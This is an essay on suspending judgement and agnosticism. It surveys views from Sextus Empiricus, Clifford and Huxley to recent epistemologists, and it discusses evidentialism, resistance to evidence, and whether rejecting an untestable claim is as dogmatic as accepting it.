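# Should one hold no opinion on questions one cannot resolve? Agnosticism, suspension of judgement, and how well people judge what they know

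## What does it mean to hold no opinion on a question?

A person suspends judgement on a question when they have considered it and, for a reason, neither believe nor disbelieve any answer to it. Philosophers have argued about suspending judgement since antiquity, when the sceptic Sextus Empiricus recommended it on all matters, or at least on all theoretical ones. Jurors do it when a judge asks them to wait for the last witness. In religion it is usually called agnosticism, and people have long argued over whether someone who finds the evidence about God inconclusive ought to have no view, and whether the unbeliever goes as far beyond the evidence as the believer does. Psychologists measure how well people can tell what they know, which matters because people often suspend judgement based on a feeling that they don't know the answer.

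### Four ways of lacking an answer

The number of stars in the Milky Way at this moment is either even or odd, leaving aside borderline objects, so there is a correct answer to the question of which it is. Astronomers estimate the total at between 100 and 400 billion, and nobody can count the stars one by one. People can lack the answer in quite different ways.

Most people with no opinion on a question have never thought about it. Graham Oppy, in *Agnosticism*, calls such a person "innocent" with respect to a claim. His example is the claim that his youngest daughter is engaged. Before readers meet this claim, they have no attitude to it. When they meet it, they should suspend judgement, since they have no reason to think it true or false. Oppy then mentions that he has no daughters, and they disbelieve the claim.

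Another person hears the question about the stars, shrugs and goes back to lunch. *Suspended Judgment* (Friedman, 2013) describes a similar case. A reader begins to wonder whether Friedman's mother once sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial, but the plumber arrives and the reader drops the matter. This reader has considered the question and has no belief about the answer, but has not suspended judgement. A more persistent reader sees that they have no relevant evidence, concludes that they have no idea, and by doing so suspends judgement. With the stars, a moment's thought is enough to reach that conclusion.

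A person can also hold off judgement because more evidence is on its way. Wagner's *Committing to Indecision* (2024) describes a juror, Jane, who has heard the first of four eyewitnesses and feels inclined to think the defendant guilty, but resists concluding this until she has heard the other three. Wagner contrasts her with Agnes, a physicist who has worked for decades on what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang, and who concludes in old age that science will never establish the answer. Unlike Jane, who is deliberately keeping her question open, Agnes has closed hers without answering it.

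### Why the absence of belief is not enough

To disbelieve a claim is to believe that it is false. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, agree that one can also be neutral about a claim. Matthew McGrath points out in *Being Neutral* that this takes more than neither believing nor disbelieving it, since rocks neither believe nor disbelieve anything, and a rock is not neutral about the stars.

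The definition is still too broad if it is restricted to creatures that understand the claim. McGrath notes in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?* that anyone can understand the claim that it snowed in Chicago on 22 December 1974, yet almost nobody was suspending judgement on it a minute ago. Requiring that the person has considered the matter still includes the reader whom the plumber interrupted before they reached a view. Requiring that the person actively resists belief is not enough either. Friedman describes an arachnophobe who refuses to form any belief about whether spiders have good eyesight, because the thought of spiders is unbearable. This person is avoiding the subject and has no stance on whether spiders see well.

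Friedman concludes that neutrality is itself an attitude. The agnostic about God has an opinion on whether God exists, a roughly neutral one. The everyday phrase "no opinion" is therefore a little misleading, since it covers both people who have never considered a question and people who have considered it and reached a neutral view.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of attitude suspending judgement is. Thomas Raleigh, in *Suspending is believing*, holds that it involves a belief, roughly the belief that one cannot yet tell whether the claim is true. This fits the stars example well, and it explains how evidence can make suspension more or less reasonable, as it does with other beliefs. McGrath objects that someone can believe that the evidence about God is poor on both sides and still believe in God. Also requiring the absence of belief would handle that case, but not McGrath's other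 case, in which a juror simply obeys the instruction to wait and has formed no view about how good the evidence is.

The attitude also limits what else a person can rationally believe, which a mere absence of belief does not. McGrath gives the example of a person who is agnostic about whether supernatural beings exist, and who knows that if God exists then there are supernatural beings. It would be irrational for that person to believe in God. The same limit does not apply to someone who has never thought about supernatural beings.

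### Being neutral and putting off judgement

On a traditional view, whether a person should believe, disbelieve or stay neutral depends only on how good their current evidence is and how well they grasp it. McGrath tests this view on two cases.

In the first case, from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, a patient has had suspicious skin spots several times, and each time the cancer test came back negative. New spots appear, and the doctor orders the usual test, which will give a definitive result in a few days. The patient already has good but not conclusive reason to think the spots are harmless. In the second case, which McGrath adapts from Joseph Raz, an employee has until tomorrow evening to choose between two insurance plans. It is midnight, the employee is tired, and comparing the plans is subtle and will go better in the morning.

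Both people seem to have a good reason to suspend judgement, and neither reason depends on how strong the present evidence is. A laboratory report due on Thursday does not make the spots more or less likely to be harmless today. If suspending judgement is the neutral attitude, the traditional view is false.

McGrath responds by separating three things that people confuse. McGrath uses *agnosticism* to mean an intermediate state of confidence, too low for belief and too high for disbelief. The *inquiring attitude* is the aim of finding out the answer. McGrath defines *suspension of judgement* more narrowly than most philosophers do, as putting off judgement, where a person refrains from forming a belief because they aim to form it later, or only when some condition holds. The patient and the employee have reason to put off judgement, and the traditional view can still hold as an account of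 agnosticism alone.

The three come apart in practice:

- An American who does not care about football, pressed to say whether Manchester United or Chelsea has the better goalkeeper, is agnostic but is putting nothing off, having no intention of returning to the matter.
- A historian reads the only surviving record of whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture, minutes before an official destroys it. If the document makes it about 50 per cent likely, the historian should be agnostic. Waiting would be pointless, because the evidence will only get worse.
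- A baseball umpire who is trying to call a pitch is inquiring, but is not putting off judgement even for a second.
- A researcher who sees little chance of progress may take a question off the agenda while staying ready to judge if better evidence ever turns up, and so put off judgement without inquiring.

It is more doubtful whether anyone can put off judgement without having some degree of confidence in an answer meanwhile. McGrath thinks it plausible that they can, and gives the example of a first-year student who opens a neuroscience textbook, comes across a technical question and feels it would be silly even to lean towards an answer.

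Avery Archer (2024), in *The Act-Attitude Account of Doxastic Neutrality*, replies that there are only two ways of being neutral in one's beliefs ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). One is an act, withholding judgement, and the other is an attitude, agnosticism. Withholding judgement is related to agnosticism as judging is to believing. On this account, putting off judgement is not a separate kind of neutrality. This simpler scheme has much in its favour, because a person who withholds judgement until Thursday and a person who withholds it indefinitely seem to be neutral in the same way and to differ only in their plans. McGrath could grant this and keep the main point, which requires only that the reasons for delaying judgement differ from the reasons for the attitude. For example, a test result due on Thursday is a reason to wait but not a reason to be half-confident.

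The two also agree, contrary to an influential proposal by Friedman, that a person can be neutral on a question without trying to answer it. In *The Attitude of Agnosticism*, the book that contains the chapter, Archer points to people who are agnostic on a question and do not look into it because they think it cannot be answered. Anyone who has considered whether the number of stars is even or odd is probably in this position.

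### Degrees of belief, and a lottery ticket

Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers call *credences* and express as probabilities from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain tomorrow thinks rain somewhat less likely than not. The natural credence that the number of stars is even is 0.5. Oppy roughly equates suspension of judgement with that midpoint, though he adds that a careful treatment would need many refinements.

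Flat belief and disbelief do not correspond neatly to points on the scale, as a lottery shows. Suppose a fair lottery has 10,000 tickets and exactly one will win. The holder of one ticket should have a credence of 0.0001 that it will win and 0.9999 that it will lose. McGrath uses a lottery like this to ask which of three things the holder may do: believe that the ticket will lose, believe that it will not, or suspend judgement.

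A ticket holder clearly should not believe that the ticket will win. There are also two reasons to hesitate before believing that it will lose, though that belief looks safe. The first is that, as McGrath describes it, a belief is something a person relies on in reasoning and planning, and a basis for emotion. A holder who flatly believed that the ticket would lose would have no reason to keep it until the draw and would already be disappointed, but most holders keep the ticket and wait.

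The second reason is that if the holder may believe that this ticket will lose, they may believe the same of every other ticket. They would then have 10,000 beliefs, each 99.99 per cent likely to be true, which together imply that no ticket will win, even though they know that one will. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. Some keep the view that belief is just high credence, which requires them to deny that a person may always combine separate beliefs into one. Others conclude that the holder should be almost sure of losing without believing it outright.

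On that second view, a very low probability need not amount to disbelief, and "I don't believe it will win" is a weaker statement than "I believe it won't". The case also raises some difficulty for McGrath's definition of agnosticism. Nobody would ordinarily call 0.9999 an intermediate degree of confidence, so if the ticket-holder really is neutral, neutrality does not depend only on degree of confidence. McGrath leaves open how belief and confidence are related.

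### Unresolved for whom?

Some questions are unresolved only for now, like the patient's, which will be settled within days. Others are impossible for one person to answer but easy for another. Oppy remarks that he may reasonably suspend judgement on whether you had Weetbix for breakfast, but that it would be absurd for him to think that you cannot know. Perhaps nobody could resolve some questions, such as exactly how many stars the galaxy contains at a single moment. The count would have to include stars hidden behind the dust near the galaxy's centre and stars on its far side. Light from the far side takes tens of thousands of years to reach us, and stars form and die in that time.

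A question can move from one group to another. Friedman imagines someone who is agnostic about Martians because there is no way to find out. NASA then announces a test but has not yet published the result. The person is still neutral, but no longer for the original reason. Questions commonly move the other way too. In the case of the torture order, the leader and perhaps a few others once knew the answer. When the official has destroyed the only record and the last of those people has died, nobody will be able to find it out.

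In Friedman's view, someone who realises that a question has no answer is not agnostic about it. An example is whether Rick is tall, if he is of middling height and there is no fact of the matter. Wilczewska (2022), in *Agnosticism about God's Existence*, makes the same distinction about religion. Some philosophers hold that the question whether God exists makes no sense, whereas agnostics think it has an answer and suspend judgement on what the answer is.

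### Two senses of "agnosticism"

People use the word "agnosticism" for both a state of mind and a claim about knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) calls these the psychological and the epistemological sense. In the psychological sense, an agnostic has considered the claim that God exists and believes neither that it is true nor that it is false. In the epistemological sense, agnosticism is the thesis that nobody knows whether God exists or, in a stronger version, that nobody could know. Thomas Henry Huxley, who coined the word in the nineteenth century, used it in more than one sense. Outside theology, people who say they are agnostic about an election or string theory nearly always mean the state of mind. Keeping the word for the state of mind, and spelling out any claim about what people can know, avoids confusion.

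The state and the claim often occur separately. Fideists are religious believers who hold that reason leaves God's existence completely unresolved, but who believe in God by faith. They accept the claim but are not in the state. The same is true of "agnostic atheists", who believe that there is no God but do not profess to know it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny is in the state. He found flaws in every argument he knew for and against God's existence, and called his own position agnostic. The encyclopedia entry observes that this may justify Kenny in suspending judgement, but that it is a different matter to conclude that no intelligent and well-informed person has a justified belief on the subject.

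Oppy goes further and doubts that a person can consistently be undecided about whether God exists and also claim that nobody knows. If God exists, then God knows it and could let others know. A person who is undecided about whether God exists should therefore also be undecided about whether God has told somebody. This argument depends on the fact that, if one of the two possible answers is true, there is a being able to reveal it. Whether the number of stars is even or odd, by contrast, makes no difference to anyone's chance of finding out, so a person can be neutral on that question and confident that nobody knows the answer.

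## Must one suspend judgement when the evidence does not decide?

Agnostics about God usually think their position is a sensible response to the evidence. Some go further and hold that it is the only sensible response, so that believers and atheists are both making a mistake. The oldest arguments for suspending judgement come from the Pyrrhonists, ancient sceptics named after Pyrrho of Elis. Their methods survive mainly in the books of Sextus Empiricus, a physician who wrote around AD 200, some five centuries after Pyrrho.

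### Equal arguments on both sides

In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* Sextus describes scepticism as an ability to oppose any argument or appearance with another of equal force. The sceptic cannot prefer either one and so suspends judgement, and peace of mind follows. For example, Sextus opposes the claim that snow is white with the philosopher Anaxagoras's argument that snow is frozen water, water is black, and snow is therefore black.

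Sextus would have us suspend judgement even when nobody present can rebut an argument. He points out that a school's arguments already existed before its founder was born, though nobody had thought of them, so an equally good argument on the other side may exist now, undiscovered. This is one of his weaker arguments. The possibility of a rebuttal is a reason for some caution, but it applies to good and bad arguments alike, so it cannot show that the two sides of any particular question are equally strong.

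Sextus also passes on five "modes", or patterns of argument, which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius attributes to a little-known sceptic called Agrippa. Suppose someone asserts that the universe had a beginning.

1. *Disagreement.* Other people deny it, so the speaker needs a reason for preferring their own view.
2. *Relativity.* How the matter strikes the speaker depends on who is judging and in what circumstances, so "it seems true to me" will not do as the reason.
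3. *Infinite regress.* The speaker gives a reason. The sceptic asks for a reason to accept that reason, then for a reason to accept the next, without end.
4. *Hypothesis.* The speaker stops and simply assumes something. An opponent has just as much right to assume the opposite.
5. *Circularity.* The speaker supports one of the reasons by appealing to the beginning of the universe, which is the very thing in dispute.

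After giving a first reason for a belief, a speaker must keep giving reasons for ever, stop at one they don't support, or return to one they have already given. If none of these justifies a belief, no belief is justified, and the sceptic suspends judgement.

Sextus does not conclude that everybody has a duty to suspend judgement. He could not consistently assert such a rule, and he criticises those who declare knowledge impossible for laying down a doctrine of their own. He reports what happens to him when arguments balance, and adds that he is still looking.

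### Clifford's shipowner and Huxley's rule

Two members of the Metaphysical Society, a Victorian debating club in London, were willing to suspend judgement when the evidence did not decide. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley joined at its start in 1869. According to Blinderman and Joyce's guide *Agnosticism*, the others introduced themselves at an early meeting as Anglicans, Roman Catholics, Positivists and so on. Huxley had no label, felt out of place, and made up the word "agnostic". The mathematician William Clifford, the Society's youngest member, read it a paper on the ethics of belief in 1876, according to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*.

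Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) opens with a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was not very well built and has often needed repairs. He doubts that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he persuades himself that it is. He reasons that the ship has survived many voyages, that Providence will surely look after the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. He watches it leave with a light heart. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

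Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths, even though he sincerely believed that the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. If the ship had arrived safely, he would have been just as guilty. In Clifford's second story, islanders accuse their neighbours of a serious offence without looking into it properly. Clifford writes in *The Ethics of Belief* that even if the accusation had happened to be true, the accusers "would not be innocent, they would only be not found out".

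From these cases Clifford draws a general rule that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He argues that the rule covers people who own no ships because beliefs are common property, which each generation inherits and passes on, so even a villager talking in the alehouse may help keep a superstition alive. He adds that believing without good reason weakens the habit of testing things, and that a society that loses this habit becomes credulous.

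One could object that the owner's fault was sending the ship, whatever he believed. He could have felt certain she was sound and still had her inspected. Clifford agrees that the owner would still have a duty to inspect her, but thinks this does not excuse the belief, because a person who has already made up their mind can hardly investigate fairly.

The shipowner's evidence pointed towards danger, and he got rid of his doubts by refusing to look, so he is not a very good model for evenly balanced evidence. His story makes a strong case against believing what suits one when other people's lives are at stake. Extending this to "always, everywhere, and for anyone" depends on the claim that small acts of credulity add up to serious harm. That is plausible for some beliefs but hard to accept for, say, an idle conviction about who will win the football on Saturday. William James replied twenty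 years later that some decisions cannot wait for the evidence.

Huxley stated his principle in 1889, and *Default Agnosticism* (2021) quotes both halves of it. The positive half is that people should follow their reason, in matters of the intellect, as far as it will take them, without regard to anything else. The negative half is that they should not "pretend that conclusions are certain which are not demonstrated or demonstrable". Huxley considered this a method rather than a creed. In a manuscript fragment called *Agnosticism*, he wrote that most people who applied it to nature and history would come to agree on some positive conclusions, for instance that the universe shows no sign of a limit in space or time. He did not rule out miracles in advance. He thought it conceivable that water had been turned into wine, and asked whether there was adequate evidence that it had.

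The negative half of Huxley's principle forbids much less than Clifford's rule. A person who believes in God and admits that they cannot prove it is not pretending to be certain. Huxley's words imply a duty to suspend judgement only if one reads them as a ban on believing anything that cannot be demonstrated, which would rule out most of history and a good deal of science. *Default Agnosticism* defends agnostics but gives little support to the negative half.

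### Evidentialism

In *Evidentialism* (1985), Richard Feldman and Earl Conee defend a version of the rule that, unlike Clifford's, is not a moral one. It is a form of the traditional view that McGrath tested, and it holds that a person is justified in taking whichever attitude towards a claim fits the evidence they have at the time. Someone looking at a green lawn in daylight should believe that something green is in front of them. Someone who has tasted sugar should disbelieve that it is sour. Everyone should suspend judgement on whether the number of ducks in the world is even, as with the number of stars in the galaxy.

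Feldman and Conee say that people "epistemically ought" to have the attitude that fits their evidence, meaning that they ought to as far as the evidence is concerned. They do not claim that people morally ought to, or that doing so is always wise. In one of their examples, taken from the philosopher John Heil, Sally has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing another woman. She also knows that if she believed it, her behaviour would end a marriage that she would be better off keeping. Her evidence supports a belief that it would be imprudent for her to hold. Separating the epistemic "ought" from other kinds protects evidentialism from many of the examples that count against Clifford's view.

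Critics reply that there can be no such obligation, because people do not choose their beliefs. Feldman and Conee answer with the example of a paranoid man who cannot help believing that he is being spied on. He may deserve no blame, but the belief is still a bad one. They compare this to the standards for an A grade, which remain the standards even if most students cannot meet them.

The principle leaves open which attitude fits evidence that leans one way without settling the matter. Mona Simion (2024), in *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension*, distinguishes withholding full belief from being neutral. A person may withhold full belief whenever the evidence falls short of what a justified belief requires, even if it clearly favours one side. Neutrality, a credence of about 0.5, requires equally weighty evidence for and against. If the forecast puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent, one can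 reasonably withhold full belief that it will rain, but it would be a mistake to be neutral. People often say that the evidence "does not decide" when it only falls short of proof, which is not enough to justify neutrality.

### Oppy's case for and against required agnosticism

In religion, strong agnosticism is the claim that one must suspend judgement, and weak agnosticism is the claim that one may. Graham Oppy's *Weak Agnosticism Defended* began as a defence of the strong version, which he read to philosophers in Brisbane in 1992. Colleagues, including David Lewis, convinced him that it was hopeless. In the published paper, he makes the best case he can for strong agnosticism and then rebuts it.

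1. When the available evidence supports a claim no more and no less than it supports various incompatible rivals, one ought to suspend judgement between all of them.
2. Available evidence is evidence that believers and non-believers would both recognise as such. This excludes scripture and religious experience. Someone who thought that a malevolent being had made the world would take the Bible as proof of the being's cunning.
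3. Suppose that the universe had a creator. The available evidence does not reveal what the creator is like. Making a universe may not require knowing everything about infinite numbers, and the mixture of good and evil in the world fits a morally indifferent creator at least as well as a perfectly good one.
4. The evidence does not establish that there was a creator at all. If creators can have creators of their own, the series has to stop somewhere, and it could stop with a universe that nobody made.
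5. So the evidence supports the God of traditional theism no better than it supports many rivals, and one ought not to believe in that God.
6. One ought not to disbelieve either. With so many possibilities, each is very improbable, but the lottery paradox applies: anyone who disbelieved every one of them would have to conclude that none is true.

Many theists would dispute the fourth step by pointing out that the constants of physics seem to be finely adjusted to allow life. Oppy's strong agnostic replies that nobody knows whether ours is the only universe, and that it would be just as lucky if a creator had happened to want this universe rather than some other.

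The sixth step treats the theist and the atheist less equally than it appears to. It allows the agnostic to think that God's existence is about as likely as one ticket winning, and most people would call someone with that opinion an atheist. Oppy wonders whether his own position would be better described as atheism that admits it could be wrong.

Oppy rejects the argument because its first two premises cannot both be true. If "evidence" means everything that bears on a question from a person's standpoint, including how things seem to them and what they already reasonably accept, the first premise is correct. But believers and atheists may then each have evidence that the other does not recognise, and the evidence need not be balanced for either of them. If only common ground counts as evidence, the first premise is false, because it would forbid beliefs that everybody ought to have.

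### Does the rule prove too much?

If the world had sprung into existence five minutes ago, complete with memories, fossils and the light from distant stars, people would observe exactly what they observe now. If other people had no inner lives, they would still behave just as they do. So if only common ground counts as evidence, there seems to be no evidence for the past or for other minds, and strong agnosticism requires people to suspend judgement on both. Peter van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, describes how philosophers have raised the same objection to Clifford. They ask for the evidence, then for the evidence behind it, and finally ask what evidence anyone has that their senses are reliable. This is Agrippa's regress, used here to discredit the demand for reasons.

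Oppy gives the strong agnostic a few possible replies. The first is to accept the conclusion in some cases. If two complete scientific theories fitted every observation equally well, one could use whichever was more convenient and admit to not knowing which is true. But few people would say they don't know whether wombats exist.

A more interesting defence is that sceptical hypotheses require a person to think they are special, either as the only one with a mind or as the target of an enormous deception. Perhaps being reasonable includes not thinking this, whereas supposing that an indifferent deity made the universe involves no such vanity. But the strong agnostic was supposed to go by the evidence alone. Oppy asks why a theist may not prefer God because the hypothesis is simple, if a reasonable person may reject a hypothesis because it would make them special. The strong agnostic can then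 only insist that the origin of the universe obviously resembles a lottery and that the existence of wombats obviously does not.

Feldman and Conee have a better reply to the regress, because they count more things as evidence. Someone who sees a lawn has a visual experience, which is not a further claim and so does not need a reason of its own. That person also has background evidence that such experiences can be trusted. Their senses mostly agree with each other, and other people, beginning with those who taught them to speak, confirm what they see.

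This works well for lawns but not for the five-minute world, in which a person would have the same experiences and remember the same teachers. To say that the evidence favours an old world, an evidentialist has to hold that evidence can support one hypothesis over another that fits it equally well, perhaps because the first explains it more simply. Most evidentialists accept this. But it is a serious problem for strong agnostics, who can no longer infer from "all these hypotheses about the universe fit the observations" that "the evidence supports them equally". They would have to compare the hypotheses on their merits, and it would be surprising if those were exactly equal.

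Oppy gives up the strong version and defends the weak one with the philosopher Gilbert Harman's principle that a person is justified in continuing to accept something unless they have a special reason to stop. People need not be able to justify each belief to everyone who challenges it, which is why they may go on believing that there was a past. Agnostics may likewise remain agnostic, and thoughtful theists and atheists may keep their views too.

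Huw Price, reviewing Harman's book, asked what happens when someone who has always believed in Ralph (the Great One) meets someone who believes in Stella (the Great One). He objected that having long believed in Ralph is no reason to keep doing so. Oppy replies that the believer does not have to convince the other side, but does need some account of how the other side went wrong, even one that an outsider would find question-begging. This standard is lenient, since almost any sect can supply such an account. It also offers little help to someone new to the question, who has no settled view to keep. Still, Oppy's main point holds without Harman's principle. People can be reasonable without being able to prove their case from shared premises, so the failure of such proofs does not by itself oblige anyone to suspend judgement.

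### An example outside religion

In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland applies evidentialism to whether a machine could have conscious experiences. Some researchers think that the right organisation of information would be enough, whatever the system is made of, and others think that consciousness depends on living tissue. McClelland thinks that both camps overestimate their evidence. Scientists have learned about consciousness by studying conscious organisms, and their findings do not show which features of those organisms are essential to it. He concludes that agnosticism is the only justifiable position, but calls his agnosticism only "hard-ish" because the problem may not be insurmountable.

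McClelland also believes that his cat is conscious, and told the University of Cambridge that this belief rests more on common sense than on science. He argues that common sense about minds deserves some trust about cats and none about computers, because it developed over a long evolutionary history that included animals but no artificial beings. If he is right, one can suspend judgement on machines without suspending it on cats or other people.

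One alternative to suspending judgement is to estimate a probability. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combined the verdicts of 13 theoretical stances on consciousness, weighted equally. Starting from a probability of one in six, it put the probability of consciousness at 0.08 for the language models of 2024, 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and 0.85 for humans. McClelland would question whether the stances have enough evidence behind them for their average to mean much. The result for humans, whose consciousness nobody seriously doubts, also suggests that the scale should not be read too literally.

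### Clifford's rule applied to itself, and to politics

Clifford's rule that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence also applies to itself. If there is insufficient evidence for the rule, then by the rule it is wrong to believe it. The rule could still be true, but nobody who accepts it would be entitled to. Clifford offers two stories and some claims about the social effects of credulity, which are thin support for a principle with no exceptions.

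One response is to claim less, as Feldman and Conee do. They do not say that unsupported belief is always immoral or always harmful, so they do not need evidence that it is. They rely on cases such as the lawn and the ducks, where nearly everyone agrees which attitude is right. One can dispute whether considered judgements about cases are evidence, but most of philosophy depends on such judgements. In *The Cliffordian Virtue*, Zamulinski instead replaces Clifford's arguments with new ones. He defends a disposition to *try* to live by the rule, and values the effort more than success. Someone with this virtue will sometimes believe things on poor evidence without having to give up the aim.

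Van Inwagen objects that people apply the rule selectively. He observes that they constantly quote it against religious belief but almost never against beliefs about politics or philosophy, where informed and intelligent people also examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. He gives himself as an example. He believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. David Lewis, whom he regarded as a formidable philosopher, knew every argument van Inwagen could offer and was not persuaded.

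Van Inwagen sees two ways to understand his own position. If evidence is only what a person can set out for others to assess, he does not seem to have enough of it, and neither do most people with firm opinions on economic policy. If evidence also includes insight that a person cannot put into words, he may have enough. But a religious believer may then have enough too, and Clifford's rule is no longer much use as an objection to religion in particular.

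An evidentialist can accept either result. Some twenty years after his paper with Conee, Feldman accepted that equally able people who still disagree after sharing all their evidence should suspend judgement, in politics and philosophy as well as religion. This position is consistent, but few people who admire Clifford live by it.

The alternative is to allow private evidence and ask how good it is. Feldman and Conee discuss a man who is clairvoyant but has no reason to think so, and who suddenly finds himself believing that the President is in New York. They consider his belief unjustified, even though his clairvoyance is reliable, because he lacks the background that supports ordinary sight, such as agreement with other sources. A wordless insight into free will or the existence of God needs the same kind of support. Defenders of religious experience say that it has this support, because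 believers confirm one another's experiences within a tradition, and critics point out that rival traditions do this equally well. The rule that belief should fit the evidence cannot resolve that disagreement, because both sides can accept it. Van Inwagen is right that anyone who uses the rule against only one kind of belief should explain why.

### Suspending judgement when the evidence is good enough

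The same rule makes it a mistake to suspend judgement when the evidence is sufficient. Simion remarks that philosophers from Descartes to Clifford worried about believing too much, and that believing too little received little attention until science denial made the subject urgent. Simion's *Resistance to Evidence* gives examples. George asks the way to Glasgow Central station, and Anna, an expert on the city, tells him it is to the right. He forms no opinion because he does not trust women. Detective Dave finds the butler's bloody gloves, his fingerprints on the weapon and a signed confession, but cannot bring himself to believe that his friend is guilty. Neda hears reliable experts say that vaccines are safe and that humans are changing the climate, and each time she thinks that scientists are sometimes wrong and that she will do her own research.

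Neda's case is the subtlest because it resembles intellectual caution. What she says about scientists is true, but it applies equally to every scientific finding, including those she accepts, and to whatever sources she consults in her own research. Like the possible undiscovered argument in Sextus, it gives no special reason to doubt this claim.

Simion explains all these cases by saying that people's capacities for forming beliefs have the function of producing knowledge, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. When someone does not take in good evidence that is easily available, the capacity has malfunctioned. This does not oblige anyone to form beliefs about everything in sight. Friedman describes a woman outside Grand Central Station who is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building, and so misses much that she might have learned about the passers-by. Simion answers that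 attention is limited, so while the woman is counting, the facts about the passers-by are not easily available to her, and she is doing nothing wrong.

This account is stricter than Feldman and Conee's. They assess a person only on the evidence that person has, regardless of how that person got it. Simion describes a mathematics lecturer whose racial prejudice directs his attention to the white students, so he never notices the black students raising their hands and believes they are not very active in class. On Feldman and Conee's principle, the belief may well fit his evidence, and the fault lies in his character and in how he gathers evidence. For Simion, the belief itself is defective, because the raised hands were in plain view. Her verdict seems closer to what people ordinarily mean when they say that someone should have known better.

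Some people who reject good evidence have reasons for doing so, and Simion distinguishes them from Neda. One example is a woman whose neighbours, who have always been reliable, tell her that vaccines are dangerous. They are mistaken this time, but she has some reason to lower her confidence in what the experts say. Simion also cites research that traced vaccine hesitancy in Black and Caribbean communities in Britain to distrust of the health service and medical science. That distrust has some basis in experience, since researchers seldom tested new medicines on Black patients, for example. Simion expects such cases to be more common than Neda's. Better and more trusted information should help these people, but it would do little for someone like George.

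Some organisations have tried to produce this kind of misleading evidence. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers published a statement in more than 400 newspapers saying that there was no proof and that the authorities disagreed. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drew up a communications plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science.

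The method depends on confusing the two things that Simion separates. In 1998 there were real uncertainties about the climate, and a careful reader might have held back from fully believing that humans were warming it. But three years earlier the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for the world's governments, had concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence. Anyone who knew that was already wrong to be neutral. The campaigners only needed people who heard "not certain" to conclude that the question was open. Readers who trusted the newspapers may have been reasonable to suspend judgement, given what they had seen, but the companies had better evidence and do not have that excuse.

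Errol Lord (2019), in *Suspension of Judgment, Rationality's Competition, and the Reach of the Epistemic*, imagines a scientist at a tobacco company in the early 1990s who has seen overwhelming evidence that smoking kills. The government is about to prosecute, and his lawyer advises him to have no belief either way, ideally with some sophisticated reasoning to support it. Lord thinks that the scientist has excellent practical reasons to intend to be neutral, but that they don't weaken the evidence, which still requires him to believe that smoking kills. He is also unlikely to succeed in being neutral, since people usually can't give up a belief because it would be convenient, so he would probably be committing perjury if he told the court that he had no opinion.

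## Is rejecting an untestable claim as unjustified as accepting it?

Lord's tobacco scientist wanted to be neutral despite overwhelming evidence. For other claims, such as the five-minute world hypothesis, there is no evidence and nobody could get any. A claim is *untestable*, in the strict sense, if we would expect exactly the same observations whether it is true or false. People often say that the only honest response to such a claim is to have no opinion, and that denying it is as dogmatic as affirming it.

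### The symmetry argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning is as follows.

1. One should believe a claim only if the evidence supports it.
2. To reject a claim is to believe that it is false. So one should reject a claim only if the evidence supports its being false.
3. No observation supports an untestable claim, and none counts against it.
4. So one should neither believe nor reject an untestable claim.
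5. Anyone who has considered such a claim should therefore suspend judgement on it.

A person who rejects the claim that there is life on Mars believes that Mars is lifeless, and that belief can be as rash as any other. People often miss this because "rejecting" sounds like declining an offer, which needs no particular reason.

Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, gives the best-known example in favour of the argument. In Gutting's (2014) New York Times interview, *Is Atheism Irrational?*, Plantinga mentioned that Richard Dawkins, when asked what he would say to God at the gates of heaven, had quoted Bertrand Russell's line "Not enough evidence". Plantinga replied that lack of evidence is no ground for atheism. Nobody has good evidence that the number of stars is even, he argued, but nobody concludes that it must be odd. The right conclusion is agnosticism, and he thinks the same would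 be true of God if every argument for God's existence failed. He adds that people no longer need the moon to explain lunacy, as they once did, but this is no reason to think there is no moon.

Philosophy Now's *Where's The Evidence* argues from consistency, asking how the "New Atheists", popular writers such as Dawkins and Christopher Hitchens, can call religious belief irrational for lack of evidence and then exempt atheism from the same demand. The Christian apologist Paul Copan makes the related point in *The Presumptuousness of Atheism* that a lack of good arguments for theism would not show atheism to be true. This is logically correct, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

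The stars are an unusually favourable example, though, because whole numbers alternate between even and odd, so there is as much reason to expect one as the other. If the lack of evidence for "even" were a reason to believe "odd", the lack of evidence for "odd" would be an equally good reason to believe "even". Plantinga has therefore shown that missing evidence for a claim is not always a reason to reject it. The symmetry argument depends on the stronger claim that, without evidence, the two answers are always equally credible, even when they are nothing like each other.

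### Teapots and donkeys

In *Is There a God?*, an article that the London magazine *Illustrated* commissioned but never printed, Bertrand Russell (1952) complains that orthodox people expect sceptics to disprove dogmas, when dogmatists should have to prove them. Suppose, he writes, that he claimed a china teapot was orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, and added that it was too small for the most powerful telescopes to detect. Nobody could prove him wrong, but if he then said it was presumptuous to doubt him for that reason, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. He adds that if ancient books affirmed the teapot and schools taught children about it, anyone who doubted it would seem odd.

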